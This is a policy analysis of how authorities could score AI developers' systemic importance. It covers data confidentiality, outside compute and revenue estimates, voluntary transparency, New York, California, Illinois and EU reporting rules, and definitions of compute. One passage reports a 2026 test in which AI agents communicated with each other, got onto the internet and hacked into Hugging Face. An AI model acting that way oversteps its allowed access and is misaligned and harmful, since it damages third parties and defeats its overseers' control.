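Developers would have a stronger case for secrecy than banks do. A bank's yearly payment total combines so many transactions that it reveals little about any one of them. A developer's yearly training computation might go mostly to one or two models, so publishing it could tell rivals the approximate size of a model before its release. Publishing inference computation would help rivals who know the developer's revenue estimate what it costs to serve its customers. US state AI laws already let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

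Governments might also object that exact figures would help foreign rivals estimate the computing capacity of a country's leading developer. This objection is reasonable for some raw data, such as the location of data centers or the number of chips at each site. It is much weaker for a yearly company total, which doesn't show how to train a model or where to attack one. The template's designers should decide item by item what stays confidential, because a general national security exemption could cover nearly everything.

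The argument for openness is strongest if being listed brings new duties. A developer would want to know that the authorities had treated its rivals the same way, and other countries would want to know that a government hadn't protected its own leading company. Secrecy also tends to help the largest firm most. In the example above, the total exposes A more than any other company, and A is the most important one to identify in a ranking.

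A sensible compromise would be to publish the method, the template, the names and broad buckets immediately, and the exact indicators perhaps two years later. Figures that companies already advertise, such as user numbers, could be published sooner, as long as readers couldn't combine them with the buckets to work out the confidential ones. The raw data would stay with the authorities. Until the exact indicators were published, a developer that disputed its bucket could not check it, so it would need the right to have an independent party repeat the calculation using the confidential figures.

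## Whether a score needs mandatory reporting

Every choice about what to publish assumes that an authority has the developers' figures in the first place. The case for a law that makes developers hand them over has four steps:

1. A score based on shares needs a value for every large firm, because the total enters every firm's score.
2. Values can be added only if they measure the same thing.
3. Firms that are free to choose will leave some activities out or count them in their own way.
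4. So anyone who wants to score AI developers needs a common template that every large developer has to fill in.

The premises don't quite establish that reporting must be mandatory. A score needs a value for every large firm, but someone other than the firm could estimate it. The need to add like with like supports a common template, but companies could agree to use one voluntarily. A law could also require figures without defining them, which would leave the authority with a complete set of numbers it couldn't meaningfully add. The case for mandatory reporting therefore depends mostly on the claim about how companies behave when they can choose, and there is now some evidence on that.

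### How one wrong figure spreads

Suppose developers A, B and C report 40, 40 and 20 units of some activity, but A should have reported 80.

| Developer | Reported | Share | Correct figure | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40% | 80 | 57% |
| B | 40 | 40% | 40 | 29% |
| C | 20 | 20% | 20 | 14% |

A's score on this indicator should have been 5,714 points instead of 4,000. B and C reported correctly, yet their scores came out 40% too high. In general, if a firm with a true share *s* leaves out a fraction *f* of its activity, it multiplies every other firm's score by

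**1 ÷ (1 − s × f)**

For A, *s* is 4/7 and *f* is 1/2, so the factor is 1.4. If a bank with 3% of the sample total made the same mistake, the factor would be only 1.015, and another bank with 200 points on that indicator would get 203. This is probably why the Basel Committee warns that one bank's correction changes every bank's score but also reports that such corrections have typically not moved any bank to another bucket. In a sample of three or five developers, the same mistake would distort the others' scores far more.

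Despite A's mistake, B still has exactly twice C's score, so those two firms are in the right order. If all three developers had left out half of their activity, every share would have been correct. Letting each developer choose its own sensible definition can therefore distort a ranking more than using a common definition that misses half of each developer's activity.

Dividing by a fixed total, as the insurance supervisors do in their main score, would limit the mistake to A's score. But that score would still be half what it should be, and A is the firm whose score the authority most needs to get right.

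### What supervisors do when a bank doesn't report

In the bank exercise, supervisors estimate the figures of banks that don't report, and the Basel Committee requires them to use public information to do so. So a score based on shares can work without a report from every firm.

These estimates, however, depend on another kind of mandatory reporting. Other laws already make large banks publish audited accounts, so a supervisor can look up much of the balance sheet and only has to estimate the rest. The committee also expects high participation, so supervisors should only need to fill a few gaps in a nearly complete data set.

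AI developers publish much less. Some are private companies, and others are divisions of much larger companies whose accounts don't show them separately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026, before a planned public share sale. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, called it the first largely audited look into the finances of a leading AI company, but they found two gaps. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the company doesn't disclose how much it earns through each or how much it pays them. The prospectus also leaves out operating metrics, which would describe the service as well as its finances. The regulator can ask for more, but its job is to protect investors, so a body that wanted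 to know how many hospitals depend on Claude would need a different reporting form.

### Estimating developers' figures from outside

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates many of the figures that developers do not disclose. Its *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes a collection of data on companies' revenue, funding, staff, product usage and spending on computation, or "compute". The group also keeps a database of notable AI models, with the compute used to train each one.

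Developers sometimes report training compute. When they don't, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the researchers calculate it from the chips and training time, or from the size of the model and its training data. If a developer keeps all of that secret, test scores can still provide a clue. The researchers fit a curve of test scores against compute for models whose compute they know, then read off how much compute would normally produce the developer's scores. In a ranking, a developer that got its results with half the usual compute would therefore appear to have used twice as much as it did.

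Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three labels, and each label stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The last column of the table shows how far apart two estimates must be before their ranges stop overlapping.

| Label | Possible error in either direction | Gap needed between two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 9-fold |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 100-fold |
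| Speculative | Factor of 31 | About 960-fold |

The "Confident" label also covers figures that developers report directly, so many figures with that label are much better than the table suggests. But the models that matter most tend to have the worst data. The estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is "Speculative" because it rests on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) points out that half of the models in the database have no estimate, and that these are mostly the leading ones. Nobody could rank developers from this data, because no leading model has a figure from its developer and almost none from the past year has even a crude estimate.

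Ritchie argues that the companies already know these numbers, because they need them for regulators, and could publish them within a day. In a longer article, *AI leaders say they want transparency* (2026), Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Daniel Bachler call for mandatory publication. Kevin Lacker, a reader, objected under Ritchie's post that companies would count the arithmetic in different ways and that operations on old and new chips aren't worth the same. That's a fair objection to publishing numbers without agreed definitions, but a template that set those definitions would resolve most of it.

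Estimates are more promising for whole companies than for single models, since a company can't easily hide a data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. It warns that these numbers are more tentative than the group's usual work. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centers could draw 1.9 gigawatts of power, which converts to about 1.7 million H100s. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, which implies a similar number at plausible rental prices.

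The evidence for Anthropic conflicts. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, around 70% of OpenAI's, but its reported cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic has a million H100s or more. For Google and Meta, the researchers have decent estimates of the parent company's chips, but their figure for the share that goes to its leading AI lab, about half, is little more than a guess. xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 H100s.

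The next table converts these estimates into shares of a five-company sample. For Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, it uses an assumed 1.8 million H100s, slightly under half of the roughly 4 million that Google probably had running. The last two columns show the shares if DeepMind's true figure is 1.2 million or 2.4 million. All shares are rounded.

| Developer | H100 equivalents (millions) | Share | Share if DeepMind has 1.2 million | Share if DeepMind has 2.4 million |
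|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.8 | 30% | 22% | 36% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 28% | 31% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Meta | 0.9 | 15% | 17% | 14% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 11% | 12% | 10% |

A strict ranking fails at the top, where DeepMind and OpenAI swap places, and Epoch AI doesn't claim to know which of them had more. A list with two buckets and a boundary at 20% would do better, because the same two developers land in the upper bucket in all three cases. But coarse buckets only help firms well away from a boundary. If Anthropic's chips did as much work per watt as OpenAI's, the power memo implies that Anthropic had about 1.25 million H100s. With DeepMind at 1.2 million, Anthropic would have 22% and join the upper bucket.

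These estimates also differ slightly in what they count. DeepMind's figure includes the compute that runs its Gemini models for Google's cloud customers, while OpenAI's leaves out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models for its own cloud customers. According to Epoch AI, including that compute might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, or by 50% at most. An extra 25% would bring OpenAI to about 2.1 million and put it first, so the top rank could depend on which compute developers have to report.

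The denominator can be estimated without data from developers. Epoch AI uses sales to estimate the world's supply of AI chips, which it puts at around 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. On that basis, OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world total. An error in the world total would raise or lower every developer's score in the same proportion, so it could move firms across a fixed cut-off without changing their order.

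Revenue is one of the few measures for which outside figures can be compared with a company's own filing. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current pace extended over a full year) had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and was approaching $45 billion. First-half revenue would have been about $14.6 billion if the annualised figure had stayed at $45 billion from mid-May, and about $15.9 billion if it had kept growing at the same pace. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic's draft prospectus shows $16.3 billion. The outside figures were therefore between 2% and 10% too low, which is accurate enough for almost any bucket. But they probably came from the company through the press, so the match is only weak evidence for the estimates of compute.

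Even accurate revenue figures need adjusting before they are added together, because companies count revenue differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic includes its partners' cut of sales in its revenue, while OpenAI leaves it out. Switching to OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10%, according to Axios's source. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts the two companies' combined revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, and Axios puts the gap between them at $25 billion. If both figures refer to about the same time, Anthropic had roughly $62.5 billion and OpenAI $37.5 billion. Using OpenAI's method for both would reduce Anthropic's share of the combined revenue from 62.5% to 60% or 61%, a change of 150 to 250 basis points. That could move a company to a different bucket if buckets were 100 basis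 points wide, as they are for banks, but it rarely would if they were 2,000 basis points wide.

### What developers disclose by choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best evidence on what developers report voluntarily. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run it since 2023. Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models that companies can adapt to many tasks. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and IBM came first with 95 points. The indicators cover what goes into a model (34), the model and its release (30), and how people use it and how the company handles the consequences (36). A company earns points for disclosing a figure, however large or small the figure is, so the index measures openness, not systemic importance.

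The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of that fall must come from changes to the test, because the researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and made others harder to meet. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that training a model had taken 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, and reported the energy and carbon involved. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures, but it was still the third most open of the thirteen companies.

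Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, usage and the effects of that usage on the economy. A score of systemic importance would probably need all of these except training data. Nine of the index's indicators cover compute, including the total for the final training run, the total with experiments, the hardware and how the company divides its compute among teams. Others cover monthly active users of the company's five main products, its largest business customers and the split between consumers and companies. Six developers, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model. That category includes the model's size, one of the facts outsiders need to estimate training compute.

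The 2024 edition was close to a trial of a voluntary template. The researchers asked companies to complete a standard report, and fourteen did. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 indicators, and several revealed their training compute for the first time. So a voluntary form can get companies to disclose a lot. But a year later, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral took part in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled their 2025 reports from public information.

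Losing half the reports after one year would make a yearly score hard to maintain, especially given which companies were missing. The researchers also had to compile reports for xAI and for two major Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek. OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted reports, but Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and none is among the five developers in Epoch AI's comparison. A score based on shares depends most on the largest firms' figures, which those firms have been less willing to provide.

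Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. For many of the most opaque topics, they don't expect market forces to bring improvement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency, and recommended requiring companies to publish information under clear standards set by policymakers. Several people helped write both works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

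Companies also publish figures voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. This is more than most developers offer, but Anthropic chose the metrics, and an authority couldn't use them to calculate a developer's share of the total across developers unless the others reported the same ones. The authority would also need to know how much compute each company has in total, as well as how the company divides it.

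Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and found uneven progress and a shift towards sharing information privately. Private sharing is bad for public debate, but it wouldn't prevent scoring as long as every developer gave the same items to the same authority.

The evidence on compute and usage fits well with the claim that firms will report selectively if given the choice. The evidence on revenue fits less well, because companies have had other reasons to publish revenue figures, though they still count revenue differently.

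### Which scores could start without a mandate

An authority could use outside estimates today to decide which developers to score. OpenAI belongs in the sample whether it has 26% or 31% of a five-company total. The authority could also publish a provisional list that sorts developers into two or three broad buckets by capacity and revenue, with no duties attached. Researchers and large customers might find this rough list useful, and mistakes in it would do developers little harm.

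The authority could then invite developers to fill in a voluntary template and use its own estimates for those that refuse, as bank supervisors do. If it used its best guess, a developer whose true figure was higher would gain by not reporting. If it used the top of the plausible range, most developers would gain by reporting. That could work for a company's total computing capacity, where the range is fairly narrow, but it would be absurd for the training compute of a secretive developer, where the top of the range could be 31 times the best guess.

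If being placed in a bucket imposes costs on developers, as it does on banks, voluntary reporting and outside estimates are not enough. A developer just above a boundary would dispute the estimate, and the authority would struggle to defend a costly duty based on a leaked memo and a rental price. The authority would also need developers' own figures to assign exact ranks or use narrow buckets. It would need them to track changes from year to year too, because a revised estimate can look like growth.

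The mandate could cover only large developers. By the formula above, a developer with 30% of the total that reported nothing would raise the others' scores by 43%, while one with 1% would raise them by only about 1%. An authority could therefore exempt small companies or estimate their figures.

Some indicators would need mandatory reporting even for a provisional list, because outsiders have almost nothing to estimate them from. Sales records, planning documents and electricity connections give some evidence of a developer's chips and power, but they don't show how much of a data center's work is training, how much serves hospitals or banks, and how much is internal deployment. If a developer used its most capable model only inside the company, there would be no customers to survey or sales to count, so anyone compiling a score without the developer's help would have to guess how much it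 used the model.

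## What AI developers already have to report

Large AI developers already have to tell a government office about the risks of using their own models internally. California has required confidential summaries of these risks since January 2026, and New York will from January 1, 2027. The summaries are written risk assessments, so a developer can comply without stating how much it used a model or how much computation that took. Most other reporting rules don't require these figures either. The main exceptions are a European form about individual models and the accounts companies file before selling shares to the public.

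California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In California and New York, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. All three states put extra duties on large frontier developers, whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models are available in one of these states, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

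### New York's register

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the closest of these laws to bank reporting, partly because New York's financial regulator will run it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, had just hired a deputy director. The office opened its registration portal on November 10. Large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

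The table lists the act's reporting duties, based on the text of Article 44-B of the General Business Law published by the New York State Senate.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Before operating in New York, then every two years or after a material change | The office, which publishes a list of the companies that have filed |
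| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed every year | Everyone |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of risk assessments | By the release of each new or substantially modified model | Everyone |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | The office and any authority it shares the summary with |
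| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | The office and any authority it shares the report with |

Of these reports, the disclosure statement is the most like a bank's template, but little in it could be scored. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a developer to give its business names, addresses, owners and three contacts. A privately held developer lists everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded one lists only those who own 50% or more, so a developer that goes public will tell the office less about its owners. The act's list of items doesn't include computation, users or even the revenue that makes a company a large frontier developer.

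Readers of the published list will be able to infer that each company on it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that its corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue. Market shares can't be calculated from these minimums. If five companies are on the list, any one of them could have almost none of their combined revenue or nearly all of it.

The fees might produce better data. The act requires large frontier developers to cover the office's costs in "pro rata shares", but it doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office divides its costs equally, it only has to count the developers. If it divides them in proportion to revenue, it will need a revenue figure from each company, defined in the same way, and the total. Each company's revenue could then serve as an indicator, with the total as the denominator, although the office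 would have collected the figures only for billing.

The quarterly summaries cover internal deployment, which outsiders can barely observe. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, gives an example of why that matters. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of which ran on an unreleased research model. The agents found a way to communicate with one another, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

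A developer has to summarize "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The act doesn't prescribe what the summary must contain, so one developer could report how many hours its agents ran unsupervised while another could offer only general assurances.

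The act exempts these summaries and the incident reports from New York's public-records law. The exemption refers to assessments under section 1421, although the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. This is probably a mistake made in adapting California's law, which arranges the sections differently. The office must combine and anonymize the incident data in its annual report, due from January 2028, so readers won't be able to compare companies.

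New York's is the most promising state regime for anyone who wants a score, because its office can ask for more than this. Section 1428 lets the office set the form of the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". Under section 1429, the office "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. The examples given are follow-up information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and sending safety frameworks to the office. These examples are explicitly not exhaustive, and the office also has a general power to make rules, so it would probably have a respectable case in court if it required developers to report yearly inference compute. The case wouldn't be certain, because a developer could argue that inference compute has little to do with any of the examples, and that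 considering a requirement isn't the same as imposing one.

The disclosure statement runs on a two-year cycle, which is too slow for a yearly score unless the office treats new figures as a material change. The public-records exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements, so if the office added computation to the form, it might have to rely on the state's general trade-secret exception to keep the figures private.

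The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, which comes to $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company in this group. The act also bans operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement, which is a much bigger threat than the fines.

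### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) has nearly the same content. It requires safety frameworks and transparency reports identical to New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The release date is the only figure the law specifically requires.

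In California, developers send the confidential documents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its portal accepts incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. California gives developers more freedom than New York does. They have 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, and they can replace the three-month cycle with another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing, whereas New York's office has to agree to the change. SB 53 creates no register or fees and gives Cal OES no general power to add items, so the legislature would have to change the law before anyone could collect figures under it.

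SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer could verify that a company meets those definitions. That is a sensible test for any indicator, but the department can only make recommendations, and these concern which companies the law covers, not what they report.

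A California State Assembly analysis noted during debate that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". It only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) likewise found no standard procedure for reporting on models used internally. They proposed a list of items to report, including how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access.

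Their list also includes the share of a developer's internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. This figure would be more useful than a prose description, but it wouldn't be enough to rank developers. They could measure the share in FLOP, hours of chip time or tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the result can differ by unit for the same company. A share also doesn't show the amount of inference. If developer A uses 30% of its 20 units of internal inference on these models and developer B uses 10% of its 100 units, A has the higher share, but B uses 10 units and A uses 6.

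Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed only if it does privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining the systems that train new models. They include models that the public can also use, so that a developer can't leave out an important internal system by releasing it. Neither state law defines internal use, so a developer has to decide for itself what counts when choosing what to summarize.

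Illinois is phasing in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Large frontier developers must file disclosure statements from January 1, 2027, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They must publish safety frameworks from January 1, 2028. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general oversee the law, and developers pay fees, as in New York.

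Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference between the laws. The annual audits also start in 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must know frontier-model safety and have no financial conflicts. They assess whether the developer substantially complies with the act and how good its internal controls are. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report. An auditor could find that a company follows its safety framework perfectly without adding up the company's computation. Still, once an independent firm audits a company every year, having it check a page of figures as well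 would be fairly cheap.

### The European documentation form

The European Union has come closest to requiring a number that could be used for ranking. Since August 2025, Article 53 of its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to keep technical documentation on each model. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include at least the computation used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, among other items. Companies must give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

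The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Model Documentation Form is the closest thing AI has to the banks' workbook. Companies use it to report the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the training time, the energy used in megawatt-hours, and the training compute. They also have to describe how they measured or estimated the compute, and the Commission has separate guidelines on how to calculate it. If two developers fill in the form carefully, an authority should therefore be able to reasonably compare their training figures.

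The form also requires developers to report how much computation a model needs for a benchmark inference task, such as generating a set amount of text. An authority could use that figure to compare the efficiency of two models, but not how much people rely on them. The figure would be the same whether a model ran the task a thousand times a year or a billion. The form has no line for the number of users, although the act elsewhere lists user numbers among the grounds for classing a model as a systemic risk.

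Companies file the form only on request, and most of it stays confidential. Signing the code is optional. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still keep the documentation that the act requires, but they can choose its format. The safety chapter also requires companies with the most capable models to send the AI Office a report on each such model. Charnock and colleagues point out that this report must describe how the company uses the model, including to develop other models, but that the code doesn't specify what to disclose about internal deployment.

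### The White House accord

The US government required developers to report large training runs under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. It now relies on voluntary commitments, which companies made on September 29, 2026, by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

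Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

None of these steps requires a company to report any figures. The accord could still help in producing a score, because it would put auditors inside several leading developers a year before the Illinois audits begin. But a company that found a later request for figures too intrusive could legally decline it.

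### What investors get to see

Securities law has produced the most detailed numbers so far. Anthropic added third-quarter results to its October prospectus on November 2, 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That quarter's revenue is 34 times New York's yearly threshold, but the state's register will list Anthropic the same way as a company that barely crossed it.

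The figures are also consistent with each other. Revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter and 144% in the second, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $4.7 billion for the first. Together these make $16.3 billion, the first-half revenue that Parekh found in the draft prospectus. This check is possible only because accounting rules require a company to count the same thing every quarter.

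Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Investors need to know about this obligation, but it's a poor measure of computation because it covers chips and buildings that the company may not use for years, and prices will change in the meantime. Current spending is also a poor measure, because some of Anthropic's computation evidently cost much more than the rest. The company blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

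American securities law doesn't require AI developers to publish a fixed list of operating figures. A company has to disclose what is material to investors, and it can often argue that revenue and costs already cover that. Strauss and O'Reilly's complaint that the prospectus leaves out operating metrics is therefore mostly about the rules. Anthropic doesn't have to report a standard count of its users, its yearly FLOP, or how much of its computation serves its own staff.

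An accounting rule requires listed companies to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of their revenue. This shows investors how badly losing that customer would hurt a developer, but a score would need to measure the harm to customers if they lost the developer. A hospital that pays a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue could still depend on Claude completely.

An authority could use Anthropic's revenue as a numerator today. But it would have to estimate much of the denominator, because private developers and the AI divisions of larger companies don't publish their own accounts.

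### Should a score build on these duties?

There is a good practical case for adding the figures to the states' existing filings. The states have already settled who must report, and they count affiliates when they apply the revenue test, which is a start on a reporting perimeter. New York has an office, a portal, named contacts at each company, funding and penalties for false statements. Adding a page of figures to its form would be much easier than passing a new law and setting up another agency. The states might not have to collect everything separately. Narayan suggests that they could share confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, and the same platform could presumably be used for the figures. The legislatures of California and New York have also found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting is necessary, and a score needs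 that kind of reporting.

The objection is to the purpose of these rules, which lawmakers wrote to prevent catastrophes and learn about dangerous incidents. Suppose a large developer's service fails for a week and thousands of companies and hospitals can't work. This might be the clearest case of systemic importance, but it probably wouldn't be a critical safety incident under the state laws, because an ordinary outage doesn't involve a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control. The laws also don't count falls in the value of shares as damage, so much of the loss to investors would be left out if a developer collapsed.

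The objection is strongest for user numbers, since a developer could fairly argue that its count of monthly users has little to do with biological weapons. It is much weaker for internal deployment, because the state laws already treat internal use as a source of catastrophic risk, and that risk is hard to judge without knowing how much a company uses its models internally. New York's office could therefore begin by asking for internal inference compute in a standard unit. It would probably need clearer authority from the legislature to ask for figures on customers and users.

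State law may also be an unstable basis for reporting requirements. Spangler reports that a December 2025 presidential order announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Where the numbers are missing

The table shows what information each regime would provide for calculating a score. "Threshold" means the authority learns only whether a company is above a set level, and "text" means a description with no required figures.

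| Regime | Compute | Deployment | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Threshold: a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Text: intended uses, and confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Threshold: a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Text: intended uses, and confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Nothing |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Threshold: whether the company has trained a frontier model | Text: risk assessments, with audits from 2028 | Nothing |
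| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | **Comparable number:** training compute for each model, on request | Text, plus the compute for one benchmark task | Nothing on the form |
| White House accord | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| US securities law | Dollars: material spending and commitments | Dollars: revenue, comparable only after adjustment | Only if material or if the company chooses |

Training compute in the EU is the only physical quantity in the table that an authority could add up across developers. But each form covers one model, and a score would need all the compute a company used in a year. The AI Office would have to request the form for every model, assign each training run to a year, and find another source for failed runs, experiments and models that the company never offered in Europe. It would still have no total for inference, which grows as more customers use a model.

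## Compute as a reported indicator

Two developers could each report their "compute" honestly and mean different things. One might report the computation that went into its best-known model, and the other the combined speed of all the chips it owns. The table shows five quantities the word can cover, using a hypothetical developer with 200,000 chips. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but averages 40% of that speed.

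| Quantity | What it describes | Unit | Invented developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of the largest model | One model | FLOP | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| All final training runs in a year | The firm | FLOP per year | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Experiments in a year, including failed runs | The firm | FLOP per year | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Inference in a year | The firm | FLOP per year | 18 × 10²⁶ |
| Installed chip capacity | The firm | FLOP per second on a given date | 2 × 10²⁰ |

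The size of a single training run is a fact about one model, so it doesn't belong in a firm's score. Here the largest run accounts for 4% of the developer's computation that year. A rival that trained an equally large model but served ten times as many customers could have used more than seven times as much computation overall.

Installed capacity is a speed, while the other quantities are amounts. Banks report a similar mixture, with securities held on December 31 and payments made over the year. Writers often abbreviate the speed as FLOPS, with a capital S, as in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). This is easy to confuse with FLOP, which measures an amount. Some proposals for international AI agreements limit both speed and amount. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, including one by Aguirre that would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and clusters faster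 than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A cluster running at that speed limit would take about 116 days to reach the training limit.

Yearly inference is probably the most useful of these quantities for scoring systemic importance, because it grows with the work people give a developer's models. But a developer that learned to serve the same customers with half the computation would halve its figure without becoming any less important. Capacity includes idle chips, and it tracks the yearly total so closely that scoring both would mostly count the same chips twice.

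Lawmakers have so far concentrated on training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing compute thresholds and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about four units of inference compute to one of training compute, and suggests combining the two by adding their weighted logarithms. That might help estimate a model's capabilities, but it would hide large differences between developers in a score based on shares of the total. If two developers used 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, the logarithms would be 26 and 27, giving them 49% and 51% of the total even though one used ten times as much compute as the other.

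### One training run, calculated twice

Developers can calculate training compute from the model's design or from the chips that trained it. The design method needs the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and then about four more operations to work out how to adjust that parameter. That gives:

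**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

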